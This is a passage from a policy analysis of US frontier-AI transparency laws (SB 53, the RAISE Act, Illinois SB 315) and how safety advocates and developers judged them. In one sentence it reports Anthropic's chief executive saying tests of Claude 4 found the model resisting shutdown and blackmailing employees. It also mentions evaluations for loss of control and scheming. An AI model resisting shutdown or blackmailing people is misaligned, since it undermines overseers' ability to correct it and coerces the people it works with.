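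The law could help meet the statement's first condition. Scientists can hardly reach a consensus that superintelligence would be controllable without knowing what developers' tests show and how their safeguards fail, and SB 53 would make some of that information public. The institute did not make this argument in its October newsletter, although it covered the statement and the law a few paragraphs apart. It connected them only through politics. Between them it cited a poll in which nearly 70% of voters thought oversight of AI companies was extremely or very important, and it presented the joint signatures of Bannon and Susan Rice, a senior official under Obama and Biden, as another sign of demand for oversight. The implied theory seems to be that each success shows politicians that voters will back them against the companies, but this does not explain how a law requiring companies to publish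 documents would lead to a prohibition.

The December newsletter carried the results of the institute's AI Safety Index, for which independent experts graded eight AI companies. The panel found the widest gaps between the leading companies and the rest in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, and attributed them partly to limited disclosure. Transparency laws directly address limited disclosure. But the panel called "existential safety" the industry's core weakness, because every company it reviewed was racing towards superintelligence without an explicit plan for controlling it. This left the most consequential risks "effectively unaddressed".

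Neither state law stops that race, and a company can comply with both even if its plan for control is weak. In one issue, the institute told its readers that the worst danger remained unaddressed and that New York had delivered a huge win. Both claims can be true, but the institute did not estimate, in October or December, how much the laws reduced the danger its own statement was about. Readers could therefore conclude either that the laws were a substantial start on the problem or that they were a welcome side issue.

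### MIRI and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

MIRI does not appear to have issued a prominent statement on either state law. Its president, Nate Soares, its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, may have discussed the laws in interviews or on social media, but no comment from them is well known. Soares and Yudkowsky were also busy promoting their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out about two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. The lack of a statement could reflect indifference, disapproval or a lack of time. MIRI's earlier fear of ineffective compromises suggests that it was unenthusiastic about the laws, but not necessarily opposed to them.

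The closest evidence concerns a different bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. It would require developers to disclose information about their most advanced systems to the federal government before deploying them. On 7 November 2025 a member of MIRI's technical governance team published a short post about the bill on the team's website, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which stated that the views were the author's own. The author had "a handful of small issues" with the bill but thought that overall it looked great.

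The federal bill and SB 53 are both disclosure measures, but their requirements are very different. The middle column below follows the post's description of the bill.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What developers disclose | Essentially everything about the system, including data, weights and architecture | A safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and incident reports |
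| Who receives it | A new evaluation programme in the US Department of Energy | The public and California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline for a new model | Before deployment | By the day of release |
| Government evaluation of models | Yes | No |
| Models used only inside a company | No disclosure | Confidential summaries of the company's own risk assessments |
| Reports to lawmakers | A detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days | A yearly summary of incidents, from January 2027 |

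Under the federal bill, a company could not lawfully deploy a model it kept secret from the government. The evaluators would look for loss of control, potential use as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure and scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals). They would also consider whether systems could reach superintelligence. The plan for Congress could recommend licensing, certification or a new agency, and the author noted with approval that even nationalisation was "on the table" as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

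The author found two main gaps. The first is international. Because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, the author wanted the plan to say how the United States could be assured that other countries were preventing it or managing it properly, most likely through agreements that governments can verify. The second is that the bill requires no disclosure before a company starts training a system or uses it internally. SB 53's confidential summaries go a little further on internal use, but California has to rely on the company's account, while the federal programme would get the model itself.

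The author acknowledged that the bill would not by itself prevent the premature development of superintelligence, but argued that it would lay "essential foundations", and listed five. The author did not apply the list to SB 53, though it makes a fair test of what a halt advocate might see in a state disclosure law:

- *A proof of concept for compulsory evaluation.* SB 53 offers little here, because it does not explicitly require any particular test.
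- *Technical capacity to assess models.* SB 53 sends documents to an emergency-management office and sets up no programme to test models. New York's office could develop some expertise, although the institute's description of it as an office that will "assess frontier models" seems generous for a body that mainly registers developers, writes rules and considers further reporting duties.
- *A precedent for imposing costs on AI development.* The author valued this even when the costs are small, and SB 53 clearly provides it.
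- *Domestic institutions that make the United States more credible in international talks.* A state office can't do much for this, since states do not negotiate treaties on AI.
- *Regular reporting that informs the federal government.* Federal officials can read the published frameworks like anyone else, but the confidential reports go to California.

SB 53 comfortably passes one of these tests and perhaps half of another. Someone who shared the author's enthusiasm for the federal bill could therefore apply the same standards to SB 53 and be lukewarm about it.

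The post does show that at least one person on MIRI's staff saw a partial law as a possible stepping stone. The author thought the recommendations to Congress could begin an "iterative process" that ends in the international coordination needed to prevent catastrophe. This is surprisingly close to Anthropic's case for starting with disclosure, so that governments gather information now and can act well later. But Anthropic wanted the information partly to find out whether further regulation was warranted, while the MIRI author had already decided that it was and wanted governments to gain the knowledge and institutions to carry it out.

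The post's praise may overstate the author's approval of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The author wanted the senators to add to the bill, and people who want a sponsor to accept amendments usually begin with praise. The bill also had not passed, so the author was judging it before Congress could weaken it, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act had both been through the bargaining that MIRI had warned about. A fairer comparison would use the author's opinion of whatever remained of the bill after negotiations in Congress.

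### PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI and its US branch do not appear to have made prominent statements on either law. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, describes the movement's central demand as a verifiable, publicly announced global pause on training systems at or beyond the current frontier. Neither law slows any training, so PauseAI's members very probably thought the laws insufficient, as most incrementalists did. The demand does not show whether they were glad of the laws, ignored them or resented the attention the laws got.

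ControlAI's case is similar, though there is more evidence of its general attitude. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the group designs policies aimed at superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then tries to inform everyone relevant in the democratic process and asks each to take a public position. In Britain it has mostly briefed members of Parliament one at a time about the risk of extinction. In December 2025, CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* reported that more than a hundred UK politicians had joined ControlAI's call for strong regulation. The group's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, criticised governments' "timid approach" and blamed lobbying by AI companies in Britain and the United States.

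Miotti used the word "timid" while speaking about a British campaign. The remark is too general to count as a response to California's SB 53, even though that law had passed less than three months earlier, after late amendments weakened it.

ControlAI, like the Future of Life Institute, has asked legislators to endorse something broader and milder than its own goal. Its *Campaign Statement* for British politicians warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Many incrementalists could sign that. The group also drafted what it calls a "surgical" AI bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. This approach makes it harder to assume that ControlAI would have dismissed a modest law on principle, though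 a disclosure law is much weaker than what it was asking for in London.

### Irrelevant, or harmful?

The direct evidence from these months mostly contradicts the claim, often made in debates about the laws, that halt advocates consider disclosure irrelevant or a harmful distraction. The institute publicly welcomed both laws as a first step, more than once. The MIRI post expresses the same attitude toward a stronger bill, which is suggestive but indirect evidence.

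No halt organisation seems to have prominently called the laws irrelevant when they passed. That view has to be inferred from earlier arguments, especially Barnett and Scher's, which imply that a disclosure law leaves the world in the Light-Touch scenario and the main danger roughly unchanged. Even then, the inference is only that the laws have little benefit, which is no reason to oppose them.

There is even less evidence that halt advocates read the laws as harmful. While SB 53 was in the legislature, one forum writer worried that a clause requiring audits only from 2030 could be very harmful, because by then it might be too late for audits to matter. The writer thought the bill was otherwise almost good, and the legislature later dropped the clause. This objection to one provision doesn't support a general claim that halt advocates saw disclosure as a trap.

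Some of the bluntest criticism came from outside the halt camp. In November, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that a large company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The group wants stronger regulation, not a halt, and its immediate concern was that Congress might adopt SB 53's terms nationwide. It criticized the law much more harshly than Kleinman had seven weeks earlier, so the harshness of someone's judgment of SB 53 in 2025 does not reliably show whether they wanted AI development stopped.

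## How did developers and policy groups read the laws when they passed?

The incrementalists welcomed both transparency laws, but for conflicting reasons. Some praised SB 53 as a first step towards binding rules, while others praised it for requiring so little. Very few said what evidence should lead legislators to go further, so it is hard to tell whether a gradual plan is progressing as intended.

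### Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. According to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), no other major AI company publicly supported the bill.

Anthropic said SB 53 put the working group's "trust but verify" approach into practice through disclosure, in contrast to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that Anthropic had seen a good idea at the heart of the earlier bill, but the field was moving so fast that precise tests would be too rigid and would soon go out of date.

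Amodei's objection is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out a general duty like SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases. Such a duty names no test, so courts and regulators could apply it differently as testing improved. A developer might complain that the duty is too vague to follow, but that is a different objection.

Anthropic supported a state law even though it still preferred federal regulation of frontier AI to a patchwork of state rules. It explained that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington", which fits its forecast that powerful AI might arrive as early as the end of 2026.

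Anthropic also argued that a law would require all the companies to disclose, so none could gain a competitive advantage by withholding information. It said that it and several rivals already published safety frameworks and test results, but that without a law, companies with more powerful models would have a growing incentive to cut back on safety work and disclosure to keep up. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had tested its models and disclosed the results while "being a profitable and fast-growing company", and that other large companies could do the same. He mentioned that the company's tests of Claude 4 had found the model resisting shutdown and blackmailing employees.

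The endorsement also listed three improvements that Anthropic wanted:

- The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was an acceptable start, but it might miss some powerful models.
- Developers should have to give more detail about their tests and mitigations.
- Regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

Amodei separately told KQED that SB 53 could go further. But none of the three improvements would stop a release or have an outsider check a company's claims, although Anthropic had asked for a way to verify disclosures in October 2024. The third matters most for a gradual plan, because a regulator with the power to update the rules could tighten them without a new statute. It could also loosen them, and Anthropic wanted the updates to keep safety and innovation in balance.

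On 19 December, the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Anthropic announced its safety framework under SB 53 and asked Congress for a national disclosure law. It wanted the law to include public frameworks, system cards at release, whistleblower protection and "flexible, lightweight requirements" that could adapt as experts agreed on best practices. The proposal was mainly to apply much the same duties nationwide. Anthropic's head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, said the two state laws should inspire Congress "to build on them", according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*.

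In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI risk. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, summarised its advice that governments should intervene "as surgically as possible" and impose the least burden that gets the job done. The essay also advised that the search for evidence be honest enough to allow for a finding of no danger. Amodei cited SB 53 and the RAISE Act as laws that spare smaller companies, and criticised people who had called for "extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them".

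Halt advocates would dispute who has to produce the evidence. Amodei wanted evidence of danger before governments took drastic action, whereas the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence wanted evidence of safety before developers went ahead. If a transparency law turned up nothing alarming, that would support Amodei's case for government restraint but wouldn't satisfy the signatories.

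### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI had tried to shape SB 53 before it passed. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), its chief global affairs officer asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already made such an agreement and had announced that it would sign the code.

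Lehane argued that federal bodies can run tests a state cannot, including tests that need sensitive national security information. This is true, but SB 53 didn't ask California to test anything. The proposal would also have weakened the law's public disclosure requirements. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, pointed out that companies disclose privately to a government agency under the EU's AI Act, while SB 53 makes them publish, though in more general terms. A company that complied through the European code might not have had to publish anything in California.

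The final law gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if the two are similar. After the signing, OpenAI praised the law for allowing for a federal replacement, saying it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Meta called SB 53 "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. Google doesn't appear to have made a prominent statement.

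Sources disagree about where these companies stood before SB 53 was signed. Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025) introduced it as a law that "Big Tech supported", while GovTech listed Meta and OpenAI among its largest and most vocal opponents. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, wrote that OpenAI, Meta and Google had all lobbied against the bill, but Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that OpenAI and Google did not oppose it. The accounts may differ partly because companies can lobby to change a bill without publicly opposing it, and can leave public opposition to others. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, noted that trade groups whose members included some of these companies had called on Newsom to veto it. The companies' friendly statements after the signing are therefore poor evidence that they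 had wanted the law.

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported New York's RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it. But by then she and the legislators had agreed to make it closely resemble California's SB 53, which both companies would have to follow from January anyway. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was backing a political fund that planned to campaign against Alex Bores, one of the act's two sponsors.

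### The sponsors and Alex Bores

The groups that sponsored SB 53 mostly praised its moderation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode called its passage "a notable win for California and the AI industry as a whole" and stressed that the law would not burden start-ups. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* that California had shown it could lead on AI safety "without stifling progress". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, responding to a complaint about start-ups from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, described the law's duties as reporting very serious failures, protecting whistleblowers and "a very basic level of transparency".

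These were sensible things to say to a governor who had vetoed the previous bill and to businesses worried about the new one, but they are weak evidence of how much the sponsors thought the new bill would improve safety.

Teri Olle, who led Economic Security California Action, made larger claims for SB 53, saying it would "democratize access to critical AI infrastructure" through CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. The act only sets up a consortium to design the cluster, with a framework due by January 2027. In a second statement, from the affiliated Economic Security Project, Olle said technology executives had held "full control of AI" until then and that the public could now hold developers accountable. But SB 53 still leaves the main safety decisions to those executives, and the public can hold their companies accountable only for the promises they choose to publish.

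Bores described two competing companies in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an opinion piece he wrote while the act awaited Hochul's decision. One spends six months on safety tests, and the other spends three and releases its model first. The slower company loses customers, so it cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. Bores wanted the state to set a minimum standard for all companies, as New York had already done for cybersecurity, and he pointed out that the cybersecurity rules hadn't driven the financial industry out of the state.

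The comparison depended on parts of the bill that Hochul later removed. New York's cybersecurity law requires reasonable security, and the June version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that their own tests showed to be unreasonably dangerous. Under the final act, the second company can still test for three months, or one, if its own framework allows it. Customers and journalists may notice, which puts some pressure on the company, but the law sets no minimum.

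Bores still treated the result as progress. In City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), he said New York had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in the industry claimed it was, but "merely a first step". New York did go beyond California on reporting deadlines, repeat fines and the new oversight office. Whether those additions justify his claim depends on what one wanted beyond SB 53. Bores himself had wanted a bar on dangerous releases, and on that point New York went no further than California.

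### Does the law only write down what companies already do?

Supporters of SB 53 largely agreed with a common objection to it, that it makes leading developers do almost nothing new. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic already did what the law required, and Brookings described much of it as codifying practices that the major companies "already claim to follow". Adam Billen of Encode said in TechCrunch's *California's new AI safety law* (2025) that companies were "already doing the stuff that we ask them to do".

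Billen added that the bill mattered because some companies were starting to skimp. OpenAI, for example, had publicly said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Anthropic similarly argued that the law ensures companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", once models become more capable or competition gets fiercer. On this view, the law's benefit would come later, from disclosures that companies would otherwise have stopped making.

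Tran also described an immediate benefit. The law covers developers that have disclosed less than the leaders, and its duties would be more than a formality for them. Tran gave the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which critics had faulted for opaque testing and a lack of public reporting.

The word "quietly" is the weak point in Anthropic's reply. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. Suppose a developer promises six months of testing in its framework but stops after three. It has broken the law and may face a fine. But it can legally stop after three months if it first changes the framework to require only three, as long as it publishes and justifies the change. SB 53 therefore makes abandoning a safety promise more public, and probably more embarrassing, but doesn't prevent it.

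It is also possible for a company to make its strongest promises somewhere else. Anthropic's December post separated its new legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. The first would serve as its framework under SB 53. The second would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. There are decent reasons for this arrangement, since a company that risks a fine for every promise may promise less. But anything that appears only in the voluntary policy is outside the duty on which Anthropic's argument relies. (A materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk would still be illegal.)

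Even the promises in the legal framework are hard to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the Center for AI Safety also expected the state to rely on whistleblowers. A company that cut its testing but left the old text online might go undetected for a long time.

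### A source of evidence and a shared baseline

Policy analysts were more interested in what governments would learn. The Center for AI Safety called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, but argued that governments need to know what frontier systems can do and how developers manage the risk, and to hear about incidents early enough to intervene before a catastrophe.

SB 53 serves the first need better than the second. Most kinds of reportable incident involve a death or an injury, so officials will often hear about a failure only after it has hurt someone. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, criticised this threshold in October in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. They observed that earlier drafts had set a much lower threshold, and that less reporting might make it harder for governments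 to deal with future harms.

Late amendments also reduced the evidence available to the public. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have made companies' risk assessments of internally used models public. Officials may learn something from the confidential summaries that replaced them, but outside researchers won't be able to check the summaries.

Singer and Phillips-Robins still thought SB 53 offered a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures" that other governments could copy. The article disclosed that Singer was a lead writer of the California working group's report, so their optimism about the group's approach is unsurprising. They acknowledged that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the law's computing threshold, even though federal tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American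 models. The law will therefore produce most of its evidence about the models that took the most computing power to train, which may not be the most dangerous.

After New York passed its law, Carnegie's Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) argued in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that the two states now had a common set of rules. Supporters of preemption had warned that each state would write its own frontier AI law and burden developers with conflicting requirements. So far this had not happened, which weakened one of their main arguments for overriding the states.

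The Carnegie paper also suggested that the common baseline might last. A leaked draft of President Trump's December executive order had named SB 53 as a burdensome law, but the published order did not. Because many people saw the rewriting of the RAISE Act as a concession to the industry, the paper considered it unlikely that many companies would fight hard to abolish such rules. Tech:NYC (2025), a technology industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a way to reduce patchwork policy. However, the industry may tolerate this baseline because it is low, and may complain about a patchwork again if any state tries to raise it.

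By February the two researchers were also less sure about the evidence. Neither law gives officials a method for analysing incident reports or summaries of internal risk, and it was unclear what governments should do with them. They wrote that, depending on enforcement, the laws might create real accountability or "prove merely symbolic". Because evidence can't inform the next law unless someone analyses it, this doubt is more serious than a complaint about one threshold.

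### First step, or narrow by design?

Americans for Responsible Innovation was one of the more demanding incrementalist groups. It called SB 53 "a good first step for transparency", but quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". It said the law lacked a way to verify compliance, standards that a framework must meet, an agency able to update the rules, and emergency powers.

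Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, similarly called SB 53 a step forward and asked for stronger minimum risk standards and technically serious third-party evaluation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation found a modest law more acceptable in California than in Congress. State legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year and can easily return to a subject, while Congress may need years to correct a law that everyone agrees is out of date, so a first federal step might be the last for a long time. This argument is awkward for Anthropic, which a month later asked Congress for a similar transparency standard, though it did want the standard to adapt over time.

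Others thought SB 53 was about the right size. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praised the law for avoiding rigid technical requirements and approval before release, which left room to experiment and to base rules on "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". Tran reported that several critics of SB 1047 had also praised SB 53 as more balanced. They included Dean Ball, who had objected to the Statement on Superintelligence, and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. But the firm's head of government affairs complained that the law still regulated how companies develop AI.

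Both groups wanted better information and worried about the computing threshold. The Reason Foundation's commentator wrote that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after four years developers could match the capability of a model trained at California's threshold with an eighth of the computing power, about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put the new model well below the threshold. So even people who wanted the law to stay narrow wanted legislators to revise it.

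They disagreed about what the information was for. Amodei later explained, in the June 2026 essay that called for binding rules, that legislators could use it to design targeted laws "when and if risks become more definite", so successful disclosure could lead to stronger regulation. The Reason Foundation's commentator thought stronger regulation might follow if disclosure failed. Useful reports would make California an example to follow, but if they became routine paperwork, legislators might turn to "heavier tools".

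One supporter could therefore see a year of good reports as a reason to keep the law as it is, while another could see the same reports as a sign that it was time to replace it. Bores called SB 53 a first step but didn't name any finding that should lead to a second step. The sponsors didn't name one in their statements at the signing either, though a press release isn't a good place to set out a legislative timetable.

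Amodei's condition is the closest Anthropic came to proposing a trigger for new rules, but it is too vague to test. "More definite" could mean one dangerous laboratory result, agreement among experts, or a disaster. Anthropic's own safety framework is more exact. It uses capability tiers to decide which protections a model needs, and SB 53 requires every large developer to describe such thresholds. Anthropic could have proposed, for example, that outside testing become compulsory once any developer reported a model above a certain tier. People could have checked whether this condition had been met, although developers define their tiers differently and might hesitate to report a result that brought in new rules.

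Americans for Responsible Innovation said the federal government should already have the legal authority to act when it learns that a catastrophic risk is happening or about to happen. This would help with a sudden danger, but it gives no guidance about a slow increase in risk, where legislators can always decide to wait for clearer evidence.

The statutes at least set dates for reconsidering the rules. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether to update definitions such as the computing and revenue thresholds, and New York's law also requires an expert report on possible changes. The California review could bring more models and companies under the existing duties, but legislators would still have to decide when disclosure was no longer enough.

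## Do weak laws lead to stronger ones or stand in their way?

Much of the argument about the transparency laws concerns their effect on later laws. Incrementalists tend to think a weak law makes a stronger one more likely, while others fear it makes one less likely. Or weak laws may have little effect either way, because legislators pass strong ones when a new AI system or an accident frightens them. If so, SB 53 might not be the cause of a stronger law that came after it.

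### How each effect would work

The simplest way a weak law can help is by giving other legislatures a text to copy. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, argued that once one state had a well-drafted law against AI catastrophe, others could reuse its provisions much more easily than they could write incompatible ones. A law can also set up an office whose staff learn the subject, and it can produce evidence that legislators can use in later bills.

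A weak law can also advance its sponsors' careers. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, a donor's review of AI safety groups, Dickens (2025) asked how likely Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, both running for Congress, were to sponsor stronger rules there. Dickens, who wants a global ban on superintelligence, called their two state bills "far too weak to prevent extinction", but thought compulsory reporting and whistleblower protection could make dangerous behaviour more visible and so raise concern later. Dickens also expected a treaty to be easier to reach if the United States, China and the European Union each already had AI rules.

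A weak law could crowd out stronger ones in several ways. Legislators who have just passed an AI safety law may feel they have dealt with the subject. Other governments may treat the first law's terms as the most anyone can reasonably ask. Or Congress may adopt the weak law for the whole country and forbid the states to go further. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called this last scenario, in which a federal law requires basic disclosure and restricts the states, "as harmful as no regulation itself".

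Opponents of regulation often also believe that weak laws lead to stronger ones. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reported that AI companies opposed SB 53, though it was modest, as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI compared it to California's 1970 environmental review law, which seemed simple but led to long court battles. Lobbyists make this argument about many bills, so it is weak evidence that the companies believe it. But OpenAI later praised the enacted law for offering a path to a federal replacement, which a company would want if it expected state rules to keep growing.

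A weak law crowds out a stronger one only if legislators would otherwise have passed the stronger one. Salib is sceptical of AI regulation in general, but his main argument, in June 2025, was that if bills like the RAISE Act failed, the result would be a worse law or none. At that time the RAISE Act still required developers to take appropriate safeguards, so his argument doesn't necessarily apply to the version that New York ended up with. It does mean that anyone who says SB 53 crowded something out has to name the stronger law that California would have passed in 2025, which is difficult after the veto of SB 1047. Crowding out is a more plausible concern for 2027 or 2028, when legislators might be willing to do more.

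### The 2030 audit clause

An audit requirement in SB 53 led to an unusually specific argument about crowding out. In July 2025 an Assembly committee amended the bill to require large developers to get yearly outside audits of whether they were following their own safety protocols. The requirement would not take effect until 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that month's hearing.

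On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Michael thought SB 53 was nearly good but that waiting until 2030 to require audits might make it very harmful. By then, Michael wrote, people might already be dead, or might have given AI so much control that their deaths were inevitable. Otherwise, AI might have changed politics so much that the rule no longer meant anything. Michael wanted audits by 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and feared that the 2030 date would stop legislators from requiring them sooner. Michael considered the likelihood of this important in judging whether the bill would do more good than harm.

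Miles Kodama agreed that the auditing industry didn't need four years. The accounting firm Deloitte had already helped Anthropic audit Claude 4, and Kodama expected its large competitors to follow, bringing in specialists from research and testing organisations. But he saw no obvious reason why SB 53 would make an earlier audit requirement less likely outside California. Another state or Congress could still pass one.

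Michael replied that policymakers elsewhere might see that an audit requirement already existed and decide that a second one was no longer important. Michael did not know whether policymakers think this way, but thought the possibility was worth worrying about.

They also discussed whether audits would work. Michael feared that companies would shop around for an auditor willing to pass them, and suggested that MIRI approve the auditors, while admitting this was unrealistic. Kodama pointed out that the bill would fine auditors who were negligent or misrepresented the facts. Kodama thought that the $10,000 maximum was too low, but that a large enough fine would solve the problem.

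The exchange doesn't show whether Michael wanted AI development paused. People who don't want a halt can also fear that weak laws will crowd out stronger ones, since anyone who wants audits soon has reason to dislike a law that schedules them late.

The legislature then dropped the clause, so the effect of a 2030 deadline is unknown. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made "to address opposition concerns", starting with the loss of the audits. The list also included two less noticed changes. The July bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, which could have extended the act's duties to more companies without a new bill. The final act replaced this power with a yearly report to the legislature recommending changes. The final act also directly crowds out local rules by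 barring California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, though few cities were likely to try.

### Illinois requires audits

Ten months later, Illinois did what Kodama had said was possible. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the law is modelled in significant part on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and is the first in the country to require independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect in January 2027, but large developers must have a safety framework and undergo yearly audits only from 1 January 2028.

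That is two years before California's audits would have started and at least a year later than Michael wanted. It supports Kodama's claim that SB 53 would not stop other states from acting. But it doesn't refute Michael's argument, which was about the effect of an existing audit requirement, because SB 53 no longer had one when it passed.

The way Illinois wrote its law makes Michael's fear look more reasonable. Illinois uses California's revenue threshold and casualty figure, and its maximum fines match New York's. If SB 53 had included a 2030 start date for audits, Illinois might well have copied that too.

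SB 53 probably had little influence on the audit requirement itself. SB 1047 had provided for outside audits in 2024, and Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in November 2025 that legislators in Illinois and Michigan had already introduced bills that included them. The Michigan bill is older than SB 53's final text, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in July of that year that it had recently been introduced.

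SB 53 and the RAISE Act contributed most of the rest. Auditors can check whether a company keeps its promises only if those promises are written down, as they are in a safety framework. Campaigners for the earlier laws also worked on the Illinois bill. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, helped shape it.

Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. An OpenAI representative told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could together create a "de facto national direction of travel". The trade group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without established national standards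 or certifications, which resembles California's reason for delaying audits. If weaker laws were crowding out stronger ones, one would expect TechNet to argue that the existing state laws had made a stronger one unnecessary, but that was not its reported objection.

Much of the bill's text came from the 2025 laws, but its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, publicly gave other reasons for acting. He said there had already been an AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. He also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous as a cyberweapon to release to the public. Anthropic would probably have publicised Mythos without SB 53, because it had published technical reports on its models long before any law required them.

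An invented example shows how far this should move someone who started out undecided. Suppose they give equal probability to three claims: that weak laws help, that they hinder, and that they make no difference. They think a state was 50% likely to require audits within a year of SB 53 if weak laws help, 40% if they make no difference, and 20% if they hinder. After Illinois acts, the three probabilities become:

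- weak laws help: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2), or about 45%
- weak laws make no difference: 0.4 / 1.1, or about 36%
- weak laws hinder: 0.2 / 1.1, or about 18%

On these numbers Illinois is decent evidence against crowding out, but it hardly separates a helpful law from an irrelevant one.

Illinois is also a limited test of whether a weak law uses up political attention, because its legislature had no earlier frontier AI law and so wasn't returning to a subject it might have considered closed. A better test would be whether California or New York goes back to strengthen its own act.

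The audits are also narrow in scope. Wisor explained that auditors will check whether a company did what its framework said. A company could follow its framework exactly and still release a model that is "a risky thing to have out in the world". Wisor thought the next step was more outside evaluation of the risks themselves, including judging when a model is ready for release. Illinois acted about three months after the deadline Anthropic had set governments in October 2024, and its law still lets the developer decide when a model is ready.

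### New York comes down to California's level

The best evidence that weak laws stand in the way of stronger ones comes from New York. When legislators there passed a bill that barred unreasonably risky releases, Governor Hochul responded with a near copy of SB 53, California's law. She wanted a weaker bill, and SB 53 was a finished text she could propose. The industry could also make a respectable argument for lowering New York's standard so that companies would face the same rules in both states.

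But a governor could defeat such a provision without SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had a similar provision, when no state had a weaker frontier law to offer as an alternative. If California had passed nothing in 2025, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act or drafted her own disclosure law. If she would have vetoed it, then SB 53 helped save the New York law, though it also made that law weaker than its sponsors wanted.

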